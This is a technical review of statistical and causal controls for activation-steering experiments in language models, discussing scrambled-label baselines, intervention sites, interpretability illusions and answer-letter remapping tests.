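The overlap doesn't invalidate the p-value. The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the labels meant nothing, each pair could equally well have been the other way round. The real vector would then be one more scramble, and it would rank this high only about 1.6% of the time, wherever the other scrambles pointed. But the overlap does change what a failure means. If a quarter of the placebo pills in a drug trial contained more than half the dose, failing to beat the placebo wouldn't show that the drug was ineffective. Likewise, the audit's near miss gives no reason to think that vectors without the concept would have worked as well.

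The test may be harder to pass when the steering vector is better. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models (2026)* found that steering worked better when the differences from individual pairs agreed in direction. This agreement also raises A. As A approaches 1, nearly half of the scrambles become copies of the original, so no effect could pass, however strong. The average from consistent pairs is much longer than a scrambled one, which would distinguish the original from the scrambles, but matching the dose removes that difference.

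Luo's group found spreads between 0.44 and 0.92 across 21 combinations of data set, model and layer, all using related Qwen models. They recommend reporting A and the distribution of cosines next to any scrambled-label result. Both can be computed from the stored activations without running the model again.

Scrambling can also remove more than the intended trait. In the pairs used to build the audited vector, the desired answer always began with "No" and its opposite with "Yes", so reversing a pair swaps the first word as well as the attitude to the user. Even if the vector had clearly passed this control, it could still have encoded a preference for "No" rather than honesty.

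Despite these problems, scrambled labels can catch errors that random vectors miss. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. This raised the rate at which they gave that answer by 64–68 percentage points. The models then had to explain their choice, and Eftekharizadeh asked whether the explanation drew on an internal record of the expert's hint.

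In the strongest case, a direction fitted to predict which option the hint had named did so with an R² of 0.95, and intervening on it had a clear effect. In all three repetitions, the effect was larger than that of a random direction with matching geometry, so the claim would have passed if that had been the only control. But a direction that Eftekharizadeh fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect.

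Given what the audit of Qwen3-14B found, it would help to know how closely the scrambled directions aligned with the real one. If they overlapped a lot, the 61–76% figure overstates how much of the effect was unrelated to the hint. Eftekharizadeh checked the size of the edits, which was comparable here. In a fourth model, the real direction passed one of the tests but made edits of a different size from its control, although both directions had length 1. When an intervention replaces or removes the component along a direction, the size of the change depends on the activations as well as the vector.

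### Can any vector pass?

Failing the audit would mean little if no steering vector could pass it, so Luo and colleagues ran two positive controls, with 999 replacements per family and 512 test items. One vector made the model continue English text in French, which should be an easy case. The other made its output less toxic, and they expected a weaker result from it.

| Model | French vector | Less-toxic vector |
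|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Passed | Failed |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Passed | Passed |

Steering vectors can pass the audit, including the requirement about the worst-affected items. In both models, the French vector passed by a wider margin than the less-toxic one, as predicted. Luo's group also tested what would happen if the exchangeability assumption were slightly wrong, using a quantity Γ that conventionally limits how far the odds of each coin flip may depart from even. At Γ = 1.10, a coin may land on one side up to 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. With that much bias allowed, none of the three passing results still passed.

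The scrambled vectors in these controls were also built differently, with exactly eight of every 16 pairs changing sign. In the example with 100 identical differences, balanced signs would cancel completely, so this design should leave less of the original direction behind. However, the real vector has all its signs positive, so it could never be one of the balanced draws, and the argument that it is just one more scramble no longer holds exactly. The positive controls therefore show that a vector can pass a closely related audit, but they provide less evidence about the one that the sycophancy vector failed.

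Outperforming the replacements also doesn't show what a vector does to the model's answers. Luo's group tested the sycophancy vectors for Qwen and DeepSeek on 64 new facts, each stated incorrectly by one user and correctly by another. They scored each model in two ways, giving four cases. When the user was wrong, steering improved the score for the true answer in all four. When the user was right, steering lowered that score beyond the agreed tolerance in three. This suggests that the vectors make the model contradict users rather than correct their errors. Comparing them with random vectors could not have revealed this, because the evidence comes from changing whether the user is right.

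### How much of the effect survives at a wide angle

Luo and colleagues knew the cosine between each of the 960 replacements and the steering vector, so they could plot effect against similarity. The table groups the replacements by cosine and gives the average effect for each group as a share of the steering vector's effect.

| Cosine with the steering vector | Share of its effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
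| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Vectors with a cosine of 0.30 to the original, which are 73 degrees away from it, had nearly three quarters of its effect. The steering vector matters, because reversing its direction changes the sign of the effect. But many quite different vectors would produce most of the same effect, so the result can't show that this one direction is how Qwen represents the concept. The families of vectors differ in more than their cosines, and the data cover one behaviour at one layer, so the exact curve may not hold in other cases.

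In another experiment, Luo's group built vectors with a known cosine to the gradient ∇s. A cosine of 0.07 was enough for an effect of 2.92, compared with 2.78 for the best of the 320 fully random vectors. A vector can therefore have a larger effect than every random vector and may still have only a slight connection to the behaviour.

The fully random vectors also had an average effect of +1.12, or 26.5% of the steering vector's. A random vector is as likely to come up as its opposite, so any effect that reverses with the sign should cancel out over 320 draws. The remaining effect is generic, meaning that at this dose, pushing Qwen in almost any direction made it score as less sycophantic.

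The steering vector seems to have had much less of the generic effect than a typical random vector. Adding it changed the score by 4.23 and subtracting it changed the score by −3.90, so by the two-sign calculation only 0.17 of its effect failed to reverse. Subtracting the random average of 1.12 from 4.23 would therefore probably understate the vector's specific effect.

### Averages that hide near misses

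In November 2026, Raj published similar controls for a much wider range of cases, the 109 different interventions chosen under the limits on lost ability. These interventions moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average. For each one, Raj drew 20 replacement directions of each of three kinds.

| Replacement | Average gain (points) | Steering vector above the 97.5th percentile |
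|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.1 | 105 of 109 |
| Random, equal KL | 0.3 | 92 of 109 |
| Scrambled labels, equal length | 0.1 | 79 of 109 |

On average, the steering vectors far outperform all three controls, which look equally weak. But the last column shows that the steering vectors had 13 fewer wins against controls matched on KL divergence than against controls matched on length, and 26 fewer against controls with scrambled labels. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gain was 8.8 points with the steering vectors and 0.3 with the scrambled ones, yet the steering vectors exceeded the 97.5th percentile in only 17 of 32 cases.

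A scrambled vector is as likely to point against the original as along it. If half of the scrambled vectors raise a probability by 10 points and the other half lower it by 10, their average effect is zero, but half of them match a steering vector that raises it by 10. The average shows only that scrambled vectors don't consistently push the probability up or down. Readers need the spread of the individual effects to see how often a scrambled vector does as well as the real one.

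Raj's way of counting gains also hides generic effects. Half of the interventions were meant to increase a behaviour and half to reduce it, and a change in the intended direction counted as positive. If random vectors always made a model more sycophantic, that would count as a gain in one half and a loss in the other, and the two would roughly cancel. Averages near zero are therefore compatible with the generic push that Luo's group found. Separate averages for increasing and reducing each behaviour would reveal such a push.

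Raj concludes that the effects are specific to the learned directions. This is well supported for most of the 109 interventions. The control can't determine whether it is true of the 30 that didn't pass the scrambled-label threshold, partly because some of the scrambled vectors may have been near-copies of the learned ones.

### How many draws a test needs

Even if the steering vector beats every replacement, the p-value can't fall below 1/(B + 1). The table lists the fewest draws per family that allow a result to reach each threshold.

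| Threshold | One family | Three families, Holm correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 |

With a single random vector, as in the disclaimer study, p can't be lower than 0.5. With the 20 draws that Raj used, it can't be lower than 0.048 for one family, or 0.14 after correcting for three families. Raj therefore treats the individual comparisons as descriptive. Together they are more convincing, because if the steering vectors were no different from the replacements, about 5 to 10 of the 109 would have exceeded the 97.5th percentile by chance.

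Luo and colleagues began with 100 draws per family, then realised that the lowest possible adjusted p-value was 0.0297, so no vector could have met their threshold of 0.01. They therefore increased the number of draws to 320 per family.

At these minimums, a single exceedance pushes p above the threshold; with 99 draws, it raises p from 0.01 to 0.02. With 999 draws from one family, up to nine replacements can match the steering vector without raising p above 0.01. Larger samples also give a more precise estimate of the exceedance rate. Four exceedances in 320 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.3% and 3%, so the audit, which narrowly missed the threshold, could easily have met it with different random draws.

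Extra draws take little compute when the outcome is a single logit, but a lot when each one requires long replies and a judge to score them. They also can't make up for a shortage of test questions. If a vector's average effect over 128 questions is imprecise, comparing it with 10,000 random vectors on the same questions doesn't make that average more precise.

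## Moving the intervention to another place

A steering vector that outperforms every replacement may still work equally well at another place in the model. A localised control intervention tests this by applying the same vector elsewhere.

Experimenters use this control in two ways. They may add the vector at a site where their hypothesis predicts no effect, such as an unrelated token or a layer that shouldn't yet contain the concept. Or they may restrict a whole-run intervention to one part of the run at a time, to see which part produces the effect. Berg and Kaiser did this by steering only the visits to one zone. The site can also be a component, as when McKenzie's group switched off random latents instead of the selected ones.

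Layers may encode the same concept in different directions, so a vector built at layer 13 may represent the concept poorly when moved to layer 25. A null result at layer 25 would then not show whether the site matters. Experimenters can rebuild the vector at each layer from the same texts, but then both the site and the vector change. Position controls within one layer are usually easier to interpret because the vector can stay the same.

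### Matching the dose between sites

Activations differ greatly in size between layers and between models. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used a strength of 4 to steer their smallest Llama model towards happiness and a strength of 1,000 for their largest Gemma model. Suppose a typical activation is 20 units long at one layer and 100 at a later one. A vector of length 10 is then half as long as the activation at the first site and a tenth as long at the second. Experimenters can match the dose in several ways:

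- **Equal length.** This suits a test for a direct push on the answer token.
- **Equal share of the typical activation.** Layers rescale their input before using it, so later layers respond mainly to the vector's relative size.
- **Equal number of standard deviations.** Li's group multiplied each attention head's vector by the standard deviation of that head's activations along it, so a head that barely varies in that direction gets a small push.
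- **The natural difference at each site.** The vector is as long as the gap between the two conditions the experimenter wants to swap.
- **Equal KL divergence on unrelated prompts.** This matches the effect on the output, but a site that barely influences the output may need an enormous vector.

No single measure suits every purpose, so a null result at a control site is more convincing if it holds under two or three measures.

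Changing the number of token positions raises a similar problem. Adding a vector of length ℓ at each of k positions gives a combined length of ℓ√k. If an experimenter keeps the combined length fixed and moves the intervention from 100 tokens to one, that token receives a vector ten times as long as each of the 100 did.

### Steering before and after a question

Martorell and Bianchi asked whether a model's numeric rating of its own state measures the state it was in before anyone asked. They had eight models hold 100 conversations of ten turns each. After every turn, they appended a question, such as how happy the model was right now from 0 to 9, and removed it before the next turn. The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. They measured the state separately with a probe, which here means the projection of the activations onto a direction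 built from contrasting replies, such as happy and sad ones. They built similar probes for interest, focus and impulsivity.

The question itself shifted the probe score. At the start of the answer, the score differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of the next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much. The rating was also more closely related to the probe score after the question than to the score before it. Among the cases with a clear positive relationship, the score after the question explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings, and the score before it explained 2.0%.

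Martorell and Bianchi tested for a causal effect by steering Llama 3.2 3B along each probe direction in 40 conversations, confining the vector to different parts of the run. The table shows how many points higher the rating was when steering up than when steering down.

| Concept | Whole run | Before the question | Last reply only | From the question on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
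| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.36 |

Steering from the question onward produced 68–104% of the full effect. If the rating reflected the model's state during its last reply, steering that reply should have changed the rating, because the altered results were in the cache when the model answered, but the rating barely changed. This can't be explained by less steering, since the strength per token was the same throughout and the conversation before the question usually contained many more tokens than the question.

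Steering changed the activations during the last reply, moving the probe score by 9 to 16 standard deviations. This shows that the code worked, but it is a weak positive control because adding a vector to the activations almost automatically raises their projection onto that vector, whether or not the change can affect later tokens.

Focus is the exception, and it provides a better positive control. Steering before the question moved the focus rating by 0.81 points, or 29% of the full effect, so a change made earlier in the conversation can affect the rating. Steering only the last reply moved it by 0.05 points, so most of the 0.81 must come from earlier text or from steering the whole conversation together. Berg and Kaiser also found that steering can leave a trace in the cache that affects a later choice, although their models could link that trace to the name of a zone.

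For wellbeing, interest and impulsivity, the experiment gives no support to the claim that the rating reports an earlier state, at least as far as these probes capture that state. For focus, it partly supports the claim for the conversation as a whole but gives almost no support for the last reply. These results come from one small model.

The effect of steering from the question onward is harder to interpret. That part of the run includes the token from which the model produces the digit, so the vector may directly make some digits more likely. Stopping the steering just before that token would test this. The wellbeing effect may also not be specific to wellbeing, since 7 of 20 random vectors of the same length moved that rating more than the wellbeing vector did. For the other three concepts, the probe vector had a larger effect than any of the 20 random vectors.

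### Changing one voice into another

Intervening at a site can also have no effect because nothing connects that site to the output. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Controllability*, studied VoxCPM2, a speech model that reads a text aloud in the voice of a short recording. They gave the model a recording of speaker A and tried to make its output sound like speaker B. They took the difference between the activations for A's and B's recordings and added it at the token positions of A's recording.

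The experiment used 60 ordered pairs (A, B) drawn from 30 speakers. A separate speaker-recognition model used cosine similarity to measure how closely the generated voice resembled each speaker. An edit succeeded for a pair if the voice moved towards B and ended up closer to B than to A.

| Layer | Accuracy of a probe for speaker identity | Gain in similarity to B | Successful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
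| 0 | 94.7% | +0.326 | 60 of 60 |
| 3 | 96.3% | +0.227 | 52 of 60 |
| 7 | 97.0% | 0.000 | 0 of 60 |

At layer 0, Zheng's group compared this edit with four others of the same combined length. Two used the same positions but a different direction, one random and one orthogonal to the real difference between the speakers. The other two applied the real difference at other positions, one where there was no audio and one at the final position. The original edit beat all four by 0.306 to 0.342 in similarity to B, and no control succeeded for more than one pair. Direction also mattered to human listeners, who judged the voice from the original edit closer to B than the voice from the orthogonal edit in 72.3% of trials.

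The final-position control is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters made the vector at that single position as long as the vectors at all the recording positions combined. The rate of wrongly spoken words rose by 11 percentage points, and the edit may have failed there partly because it was too strong for one position. By contrast, the original edit worked over a wide range of lengths. In a smaller test with 25 pairs, the gain was 0.186 at half the natural length, 0.387 at the natural length and 0.342 at five times that length.

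Zheng and colleagues give a simple explanation for the null result at layer 7. Layer 7 is the last layer in its part of the model, and only the final position's output goes on to the part that generates sound. If an edit is made at the recording positions after layer 7, no later attention heads can carry it to the final position, so any vector added there would have failed. The result shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor predictor of where an edit will work. But it can't show whether the speaker's identity matters at layer 7, because the experiment would have given the same null result either way.

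Layer 5 is more informative. None of the 25 pairs succeeded there, although two later layers could still have carried the edit forward.

Language models also have places where an intervention can't affect the output. The next token's logits come from the last token's vector alone, so adding a vector to an earlier token after the last layer can't change them. Experimenters should rule out such places before they count a null result as evidence that an effect is localised.

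### Edits that fail at layer 10 and work at layer 15

In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) found a difference between layers that a missing connection can't explain. They studied the choice between "gave the child the ball" and "gave the ball to the child". People and language models tend to repeat whichever form they have just read, which linguists call structural priming. Verbs also have a bias, meaning that some occur more often in one form than the other.

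The experimenters ran Llama-2-13B on sets of sentences that shared a verb and a form, and averaged its activations at the last verb to make a steering vector. They then added this vector at the same layer, at the verb of a new sentence, and measured whether the model's preference moved towards the form in the original sentences. They could also edit a vector before adding it, using regression to find the direction along which a variable changed across the vectors, then moving the vector along that direction to a chosen value.

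One variable was the verb's bias b, the model's average preference for the form with "to", on a scale from 0 to 1. The other combined this bias with the form the model had actually read:

e = b − s

Here s is 1 if the sentences used the form with "to" and 0 if they used the other form. Zhou and colleagues call e an error signal because it measures how far the sentences departed from what the model would predict from the verb.

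Editing the verb bias changed the model's preference from layer 5 onward. Editing the error signal had almost no effect at layer 10 but a clear effect at layer 15. The verb-bias edits are a positive control because they show that a change made this early can reach the output. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the early layers hold the ingredients separately and that the model combines them later.

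That explanation is plausible, but others remain. The experiment used a new vector and a new regression at each layer, so the error direction may simply have been less accurate at layer 10. Its predictions of the error signal for verbs outside the training data improved through the early layers and were best between layers 17 and 23. Even the unedited vectors produced normal priming only from layer 15, so editing one part of them had little chance of working at an earlier layer. The tests also skipped layers 11 to 14, so they can't show where in that range the change occurs.

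Probe accuracy was again a poor guide to where edits would work. A probe could identify the form of the original sentences almost perfectly from about layer 5, well before the layers where error-signal edits worked. For verb bias, however, edits already worked at layer 5, where the probe still performed poorly on new verbs.

The success at layer 15 doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction either. When the model reads the sentences themselves, a surprising combination of verb and form has a stronger priming effect than an expected one. The unedited steering vectors contain information about the error, and editing that information changes the output, but adding the unedited vectors doesn't reproduce the stronger effect of surprising combinations.

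### Where an edit works and where a fact is stored

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found where a model stores something. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this inference with 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. The experiments changed the model's weights rather than its activations, but the inference is the same in both cases.

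Hase's group first located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. The method then copies the original activations back at a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact. The group then edited the weights at a single layer to make the model give a false answer, and compared how well the edit worked with the tracing result at that layer.

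If edits worked best where the model stored the fact, edit success should have risen with the tracing result. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the editing method's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Average success exceeded 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase's group also tried four editing methods on five versions of the task. On average, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in those tests, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

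The proposed explanation is that information builds up over many layers, and a strong edit at one layer can override what the others contribute, so many layers could hold a given fact even though only some do. Tracing is used to find where the fact normally travels, which may not be the only place where an experimenter can change the answer. Tracing was most informative when the editing task resembled it most closely, with the same noisy input and the same correct answer as the target.

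Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about steering itself. They repeated the truthfulness experiment by Li's group, which steered a small set of attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. In Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, they compared steering 16 selected heads with steering 16 random sets of 16 heads. When they used vectors built from average differences, steering the selected heads worked far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random ones often had no noticeable effect.

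The selected heads had passed a site control by the usual standard. But the experiment used the same activations to select the heads and to build their vectors, so a head with a poor probe probably also got a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained an edit for each set of heads, optimizing it to make the model prefer true answers to false ones. With these edits, random sets often did as well as the selected set, and both came close to the result of training the output weights of all the heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

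The trained edits were more flexible than ordinary steering vectors. Each edit added a vector only at its chosen head, but its strength varied from token to token depending on the outputs of all the heads in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore use information from other heads in that layer, including selected ones, which makes the result weaker evidence about where information about truth comes from. The result still shows that an experimenter can control truthfulness through many different heads, so success at one set of heads can't show that the set is special.

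Their experiment also shows that the original comparison was flawed, because steering at the random heads had failed only with vectors made by one method. A fair site control therefore needs a serious attempt to make steering work at the control site, as well as equal steering strength.

### Patching a path the model doesn't use

Hase's group showed that edits can succeed where the model doesn't seem to store a fact. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer one way this could happen. They studied interventions that copy the component along a single direction from one run into another. Let v be a direction of length 1, h the activation in the current run and g the activation in the other run. The intervention gives

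h′ = h + (g·v − h·v) v

This can change the answer only if the two runs differ along v and a change along v can affect the output. Makelov et al. point out that v can get these properties by combining two unrelated directions. Activations along the first differ between the runs but have no connection to the output, while activations along the second could change the output but normally stay the same.

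For example, their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second. The output is therefore x. It comes entirely from the third value, because the second is always zero and the first isn't used.

Suppose the current input is 1 and the other input is 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Let v point equally along the first two values, as (1, 1, 0)/√2. The runs differ by 4/√2 along v, so the intervention adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the intervention didn't change the third value, the only one that normally determines the output.

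Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and argue that it is likely to be common inside feed-forward networks and less common in the residual stream. They also link it to Hase's result, because a weight edit could activate such an unused path whether or not the layer stores the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Makelov's group tested for an illusion by keeping only the part of v that the next set of weights can read. If the effect mostly disappeared, they classed the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the direction (0, 0, 1), which picks out the value that carries the answer in the toy network. The readable part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and intervening with it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly classes this direction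 as illusory.

Rescaling the readable part to length 1, as Makelov's group did in their code, helps in the toy network, although Wu's group say it would make matters worse. Without rescaling, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps 40% of its effect and the correct one only 20%. With rescaling, both give an output of 5, because their readable parts differ only in length. Wu's group are therefore right that the test can't separate the two directions here.

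Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. In GPT-2, Makelov's group looked for a direction that encodes which of two names comes first in a sentence. Interventions in the feed-forward layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model normally solves the task 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the search failed to find any relevant structure. Makelov's group had relied on how far the intervention shifted the logits, which can change a lot without changing the answer.

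Whichever label is right, an intervention can produce the right output through a value that never varies in normal use. Ordinary steering can do this too, since adding 2 to the second value in the toy network also turns an output of 1 into 5. Experimenters can check for this by measuring whether activations naturally vary along the part of the direction that affects later layers.

### When later layers cancel the change

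A control site may also show no effect because later layers compensate for the intervention. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that some normally inactive components take over when an experimenter removes an earlier one. Suppose a head raises the correct answer's logit by 2, and removing it causes a later head to add 1.7. The logit then falls by only 0.3, which makes the first head look much less important than it normally is.

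Later layers could also cancel an added vector. They may write something close to its opposite into the residual stream, or their attention heads may bring back the original information from tokens the experimenter didn't change. This could be why Shih's group achieved so little by copying the natural activation at only one layer, since later layers could still read the scrambled examples elsewhere in the prompt.

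An edit can also fail because the model has a second source of the same information. In another speech model, dots.tts, Zheng and colleagues edited the main network at three layers and did not produce the target voice in any of the 60 pairs. The part of the model that generates sound received a separate numerical summary of the original speaker's voice, which these edits left unchanged. When they disabled that summary, similarity to the original speaker fell from 0.849 to 0.006. The failed edits therefore don't show that the main network lacks information about the speaker.

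Comparisons between layers are ambiguous because later layers can compensate for an edit. If a vector works at layer 30 but not at layer 10, the model may form the concept somewhere in between, or the extra 20 layers may have cancelled the earlier edit. The verb-bias edits are some evidence against cancellation, since they worked from layer 5 onward, and later layers would have had to cancel the error-signal edits but not the verb-bias ones.

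To test for compensation, an experimenter can record the outputs of later components in an unsteered run, then steer at the control site while holding some of those outputs at their recorded values. If the behaviour now changes, the held components were cancelling the intervention. Holding only a few at a time is best, because the same components may also be needed to carry the effect forward. If all of them were held, only the vector's direct contribution to the logits would remain.

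## Whether steering changes the judgement or only the answer token

A vector's direct contribution to the logits matters most when the outcome is a single token. Many steering experiments ask a multiple-choice question and compare the probabilities of the answer letters. The model writes no text that could be incoherent or need grading. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), which relies mainly on replies graded by an AI judge, adds a forced-choice test for this reason. Probabilities also show changes too small to alter the model's choice. When *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) recorded the chosen options on a personality questionnaire, the answers changed in steps as the steering strength increased.

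Under forced-choice scoring, a vector that makes the model prefer the letter C can get the same score as one that changes its judgement. Choosing the layer with the largest effect can make this problem worse. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a vector's effect on a target token depended on how strongly the vector promotes that token through the model's output vectors, so the chosen layer may be the one where the vector promotes the token most strongly.

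### Reassigning the letters

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two possibilities by keeping the steering vector fixed and changing what the answer letters mean. It used NormBank, a collection of social norms that depend on the situation. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had to answer A for taboo, B for normal or C for expected.

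The experimenters recorded activations at the end of the prompt, just before the answer letter, and subtracted the average for one label from the average for another. This gave three vectors per model: taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected. At that point, a model that judges correctly is about to output C for the chef and A for the engineer, so the difference can contain a preference for C over A as well as anything that represents the judgement.

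They then tested the vectors on new situations with the letters reassigned. Under the mapping E/T/N, A means expected, B means taboo and C means normal. Let Δs be the change that steering causes in a letter's log-probability. For the taboo-to-expected vector, the two effects are

letter effect = Δs(C) − Δs(A)

meaning effect = Δs(A) − Δs(B)

The letter effect compares the letters that meant "expected" and "taboo" when the experimenters built the vector. The meaning effect compares the letters that have those meanings now. Averaged over the three vectors and four models, and after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length, the letter effect was 3.00 and the meaning effect was −0.33. Steering therefore multiplied the odds of the old target letter against the old source letter by 20 and lowered the odds of the intended answer by about 28%.

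| A / B / C mean | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

In the original format the two effects are the same quantity, so no amount of testing there could have separated them.

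The vectors may still have carried some meaning, because pushing letters alone would have scored lower than −0.33. If each vector only raised its target letter, lowered its source letter by the same amount and left the third letter unchanged, the taboo-to-expected vector under E/T/N would lower A, which now means "expected", and leave B unchanged. The meaning effect would then be minus half the letter effect, or about −1.5.

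The last three rows, in which two letters have swapped places, give a rough estimate of each part. On the same assumption, a pure letter push averages zero in their meaning column, and a pure change of meaning averages zero in their letter column. The actual averages, 3.63 for the letter and 0.92 for the meaning, add up to 4.55. This is close to the original 4.63, so about four fifths of the original gain came from the letters. The individual rows vary widely, so this fraction holds only on average.

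Gao and colleagues repeated the test with the attention-head method that Li's group had used for truthfulness. In the three models where that method worked in the original format, the letter effect was positive under every remapping, while the meaning effect ranged from −3.05 to 1.71.

### New symbols and new rows

In the first test, A was always in the top row and C in the bottom one, so the vectors could have been steering the model towards a row rather than a letter. Gao and colleagues therefore crossed the six mappings with six row orders and three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), which made 108 conditions. If a vector originally steered the model towards C in the third row, a letter effect would favour C, or its counterparts Z and 3, in any row, while a row effect would favour whichever symbol was in the third row.

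| Model | Meaning effect | Letter effect | Row effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The steering effect depended more on an option's symbol than on its row in all four models, and more on the symbol than on the meaning in all but Qwen. The models differed in how far the effect carried over to new symbols. Replacing A/B/C with X/Y/Z reduced the letter effect from 3.36 to 0.28 in Gemma, but only from 2.66 to 1.55 in Qwen. Gemma's vectors seem mostly tied to the tokens A, B and C. Gao's group warn that even Qwen's result is not evidence that a model represents an abstract "third option".

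Without steering, the models chose the right label only about half the time, compared with a third for guessing, and this low accuracy could have weakened the meaning effect. But the letter effect was still larger than the meaning effect on the 309 pairs of situations that a model had classified correctly under all six A/B/C mappings.

### The part of the vector that moves the letters

To find out which part of a vector pushes the letters, Gao and colleagues computed the gradient of the difference between two letters' logits,

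g = ∇ₕ [z(A) − z(B)]

where h is the activation at the steered position and z is a logit, so g points the way that raises the preference for A over B fastest. They collected gradients for all three pairs of letters over many prompts, then found the 4 to 16 directions that captured most of them. Finally they split each steering vector into the part within those directions and the remainder.

The output-sensitive part of the vector had 15.4% of its squared length (39% of its length) but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. The remainder produced 1.0%.

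These figures are not very surprising. For a small intervention, the change in a logit difference is about g·v, and the experimenters had chosen the directions to contain nearly all of g. Any vector that moves the letters must therefore do so mainly through those directions, even if it works by changing the judgement. Two comparisons are more informative. Random vectors of the same length drawn from those directions had less than a twentieth of the effect, so the steering vector is specifically aligned with the letters it favours. Removing the output-sensitive part did not reveal a meaning effect masked by the letters.

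The experimenters also built a baseline from the gradients. They averaged the gradients that favour the original target letter over the source letter and scaled the result to the length of the steering vector. This baseline uses the prompts but not the correct answers, so nothing in it distinguishes a chef from an engineer. Over the five remappings, it shifted the gap between the two letters' probabilities by 41.7 percentage points, compared with 21.5 for the steering vector and 15.2 for a plain difference between the two letters' output vectors.

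A steering vector that encodes a judgement should have an effect that this baseline can't produce. Subtracting the reported gaps between letter and meaning effects gives average meaning effects of −10.9 points for the gradient vector and −2.1 for the steering vector. The steering vector did better on this measure only because it moved the answer less far in the wrong direction.

### Tasks where the vector followed the meaning

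On Social Chemistry 101, a collection of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the average meaning effect was positive and larger than the letter effect under all five remappings. Gao and colleagues treat this as a difference between tasks, but note that the set-up also differed in other ways. The important difference may be the layer. For Social Chemistry, they steered three of the four models near the middle layers. On NormBank, the meaning effect was also slightly larger than the letter effect near the middle, and the letter effect became larger only at later layers. Nobody has tested whether the meaning effect stays larger on Social Chemistry at those later layers.

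The other exception is Qwen on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The layer can't explain this exception. The letter effect exceeded the meaning effect by 1.3 to 3.1 on average in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but in Qwen the meaning effect was larger by 2.0. Qwen was also the most accurate on average, but ability alone doesn't explain the difference, because Gemma was nearly as accurate and had the largest letter effect relative to its meaning effect.

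A partial remedy is to build a vector under each of the six mappings and average them, so that the letter preferences cancel. This lowered the letter effect relative to the meaning effect in every model, and in Llama and Gemma the meaning effect became the larger of the two. The gain in the original A/B/C format fell from 4.62 to 1.26, so choosing a vector by that score alone would have favoured the worse one. The averaged vector was tested on the same six mappings used to build it, so it is less clear how well the remedy works in a new format.

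Steering that follows the meaning doesn't necessarily improve the model's judgement. Gao and colleagues tested whether steering helped the models rate the expected situation in a matched pair (the chef) above the taboo one (the engineer). Both the original and the averaged vectors made this ranking 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than random vectors did. They moved both situations towards "expected". That is acceptable for a vector meant to make a model more lenient, but not for one meant to make it understand norms.

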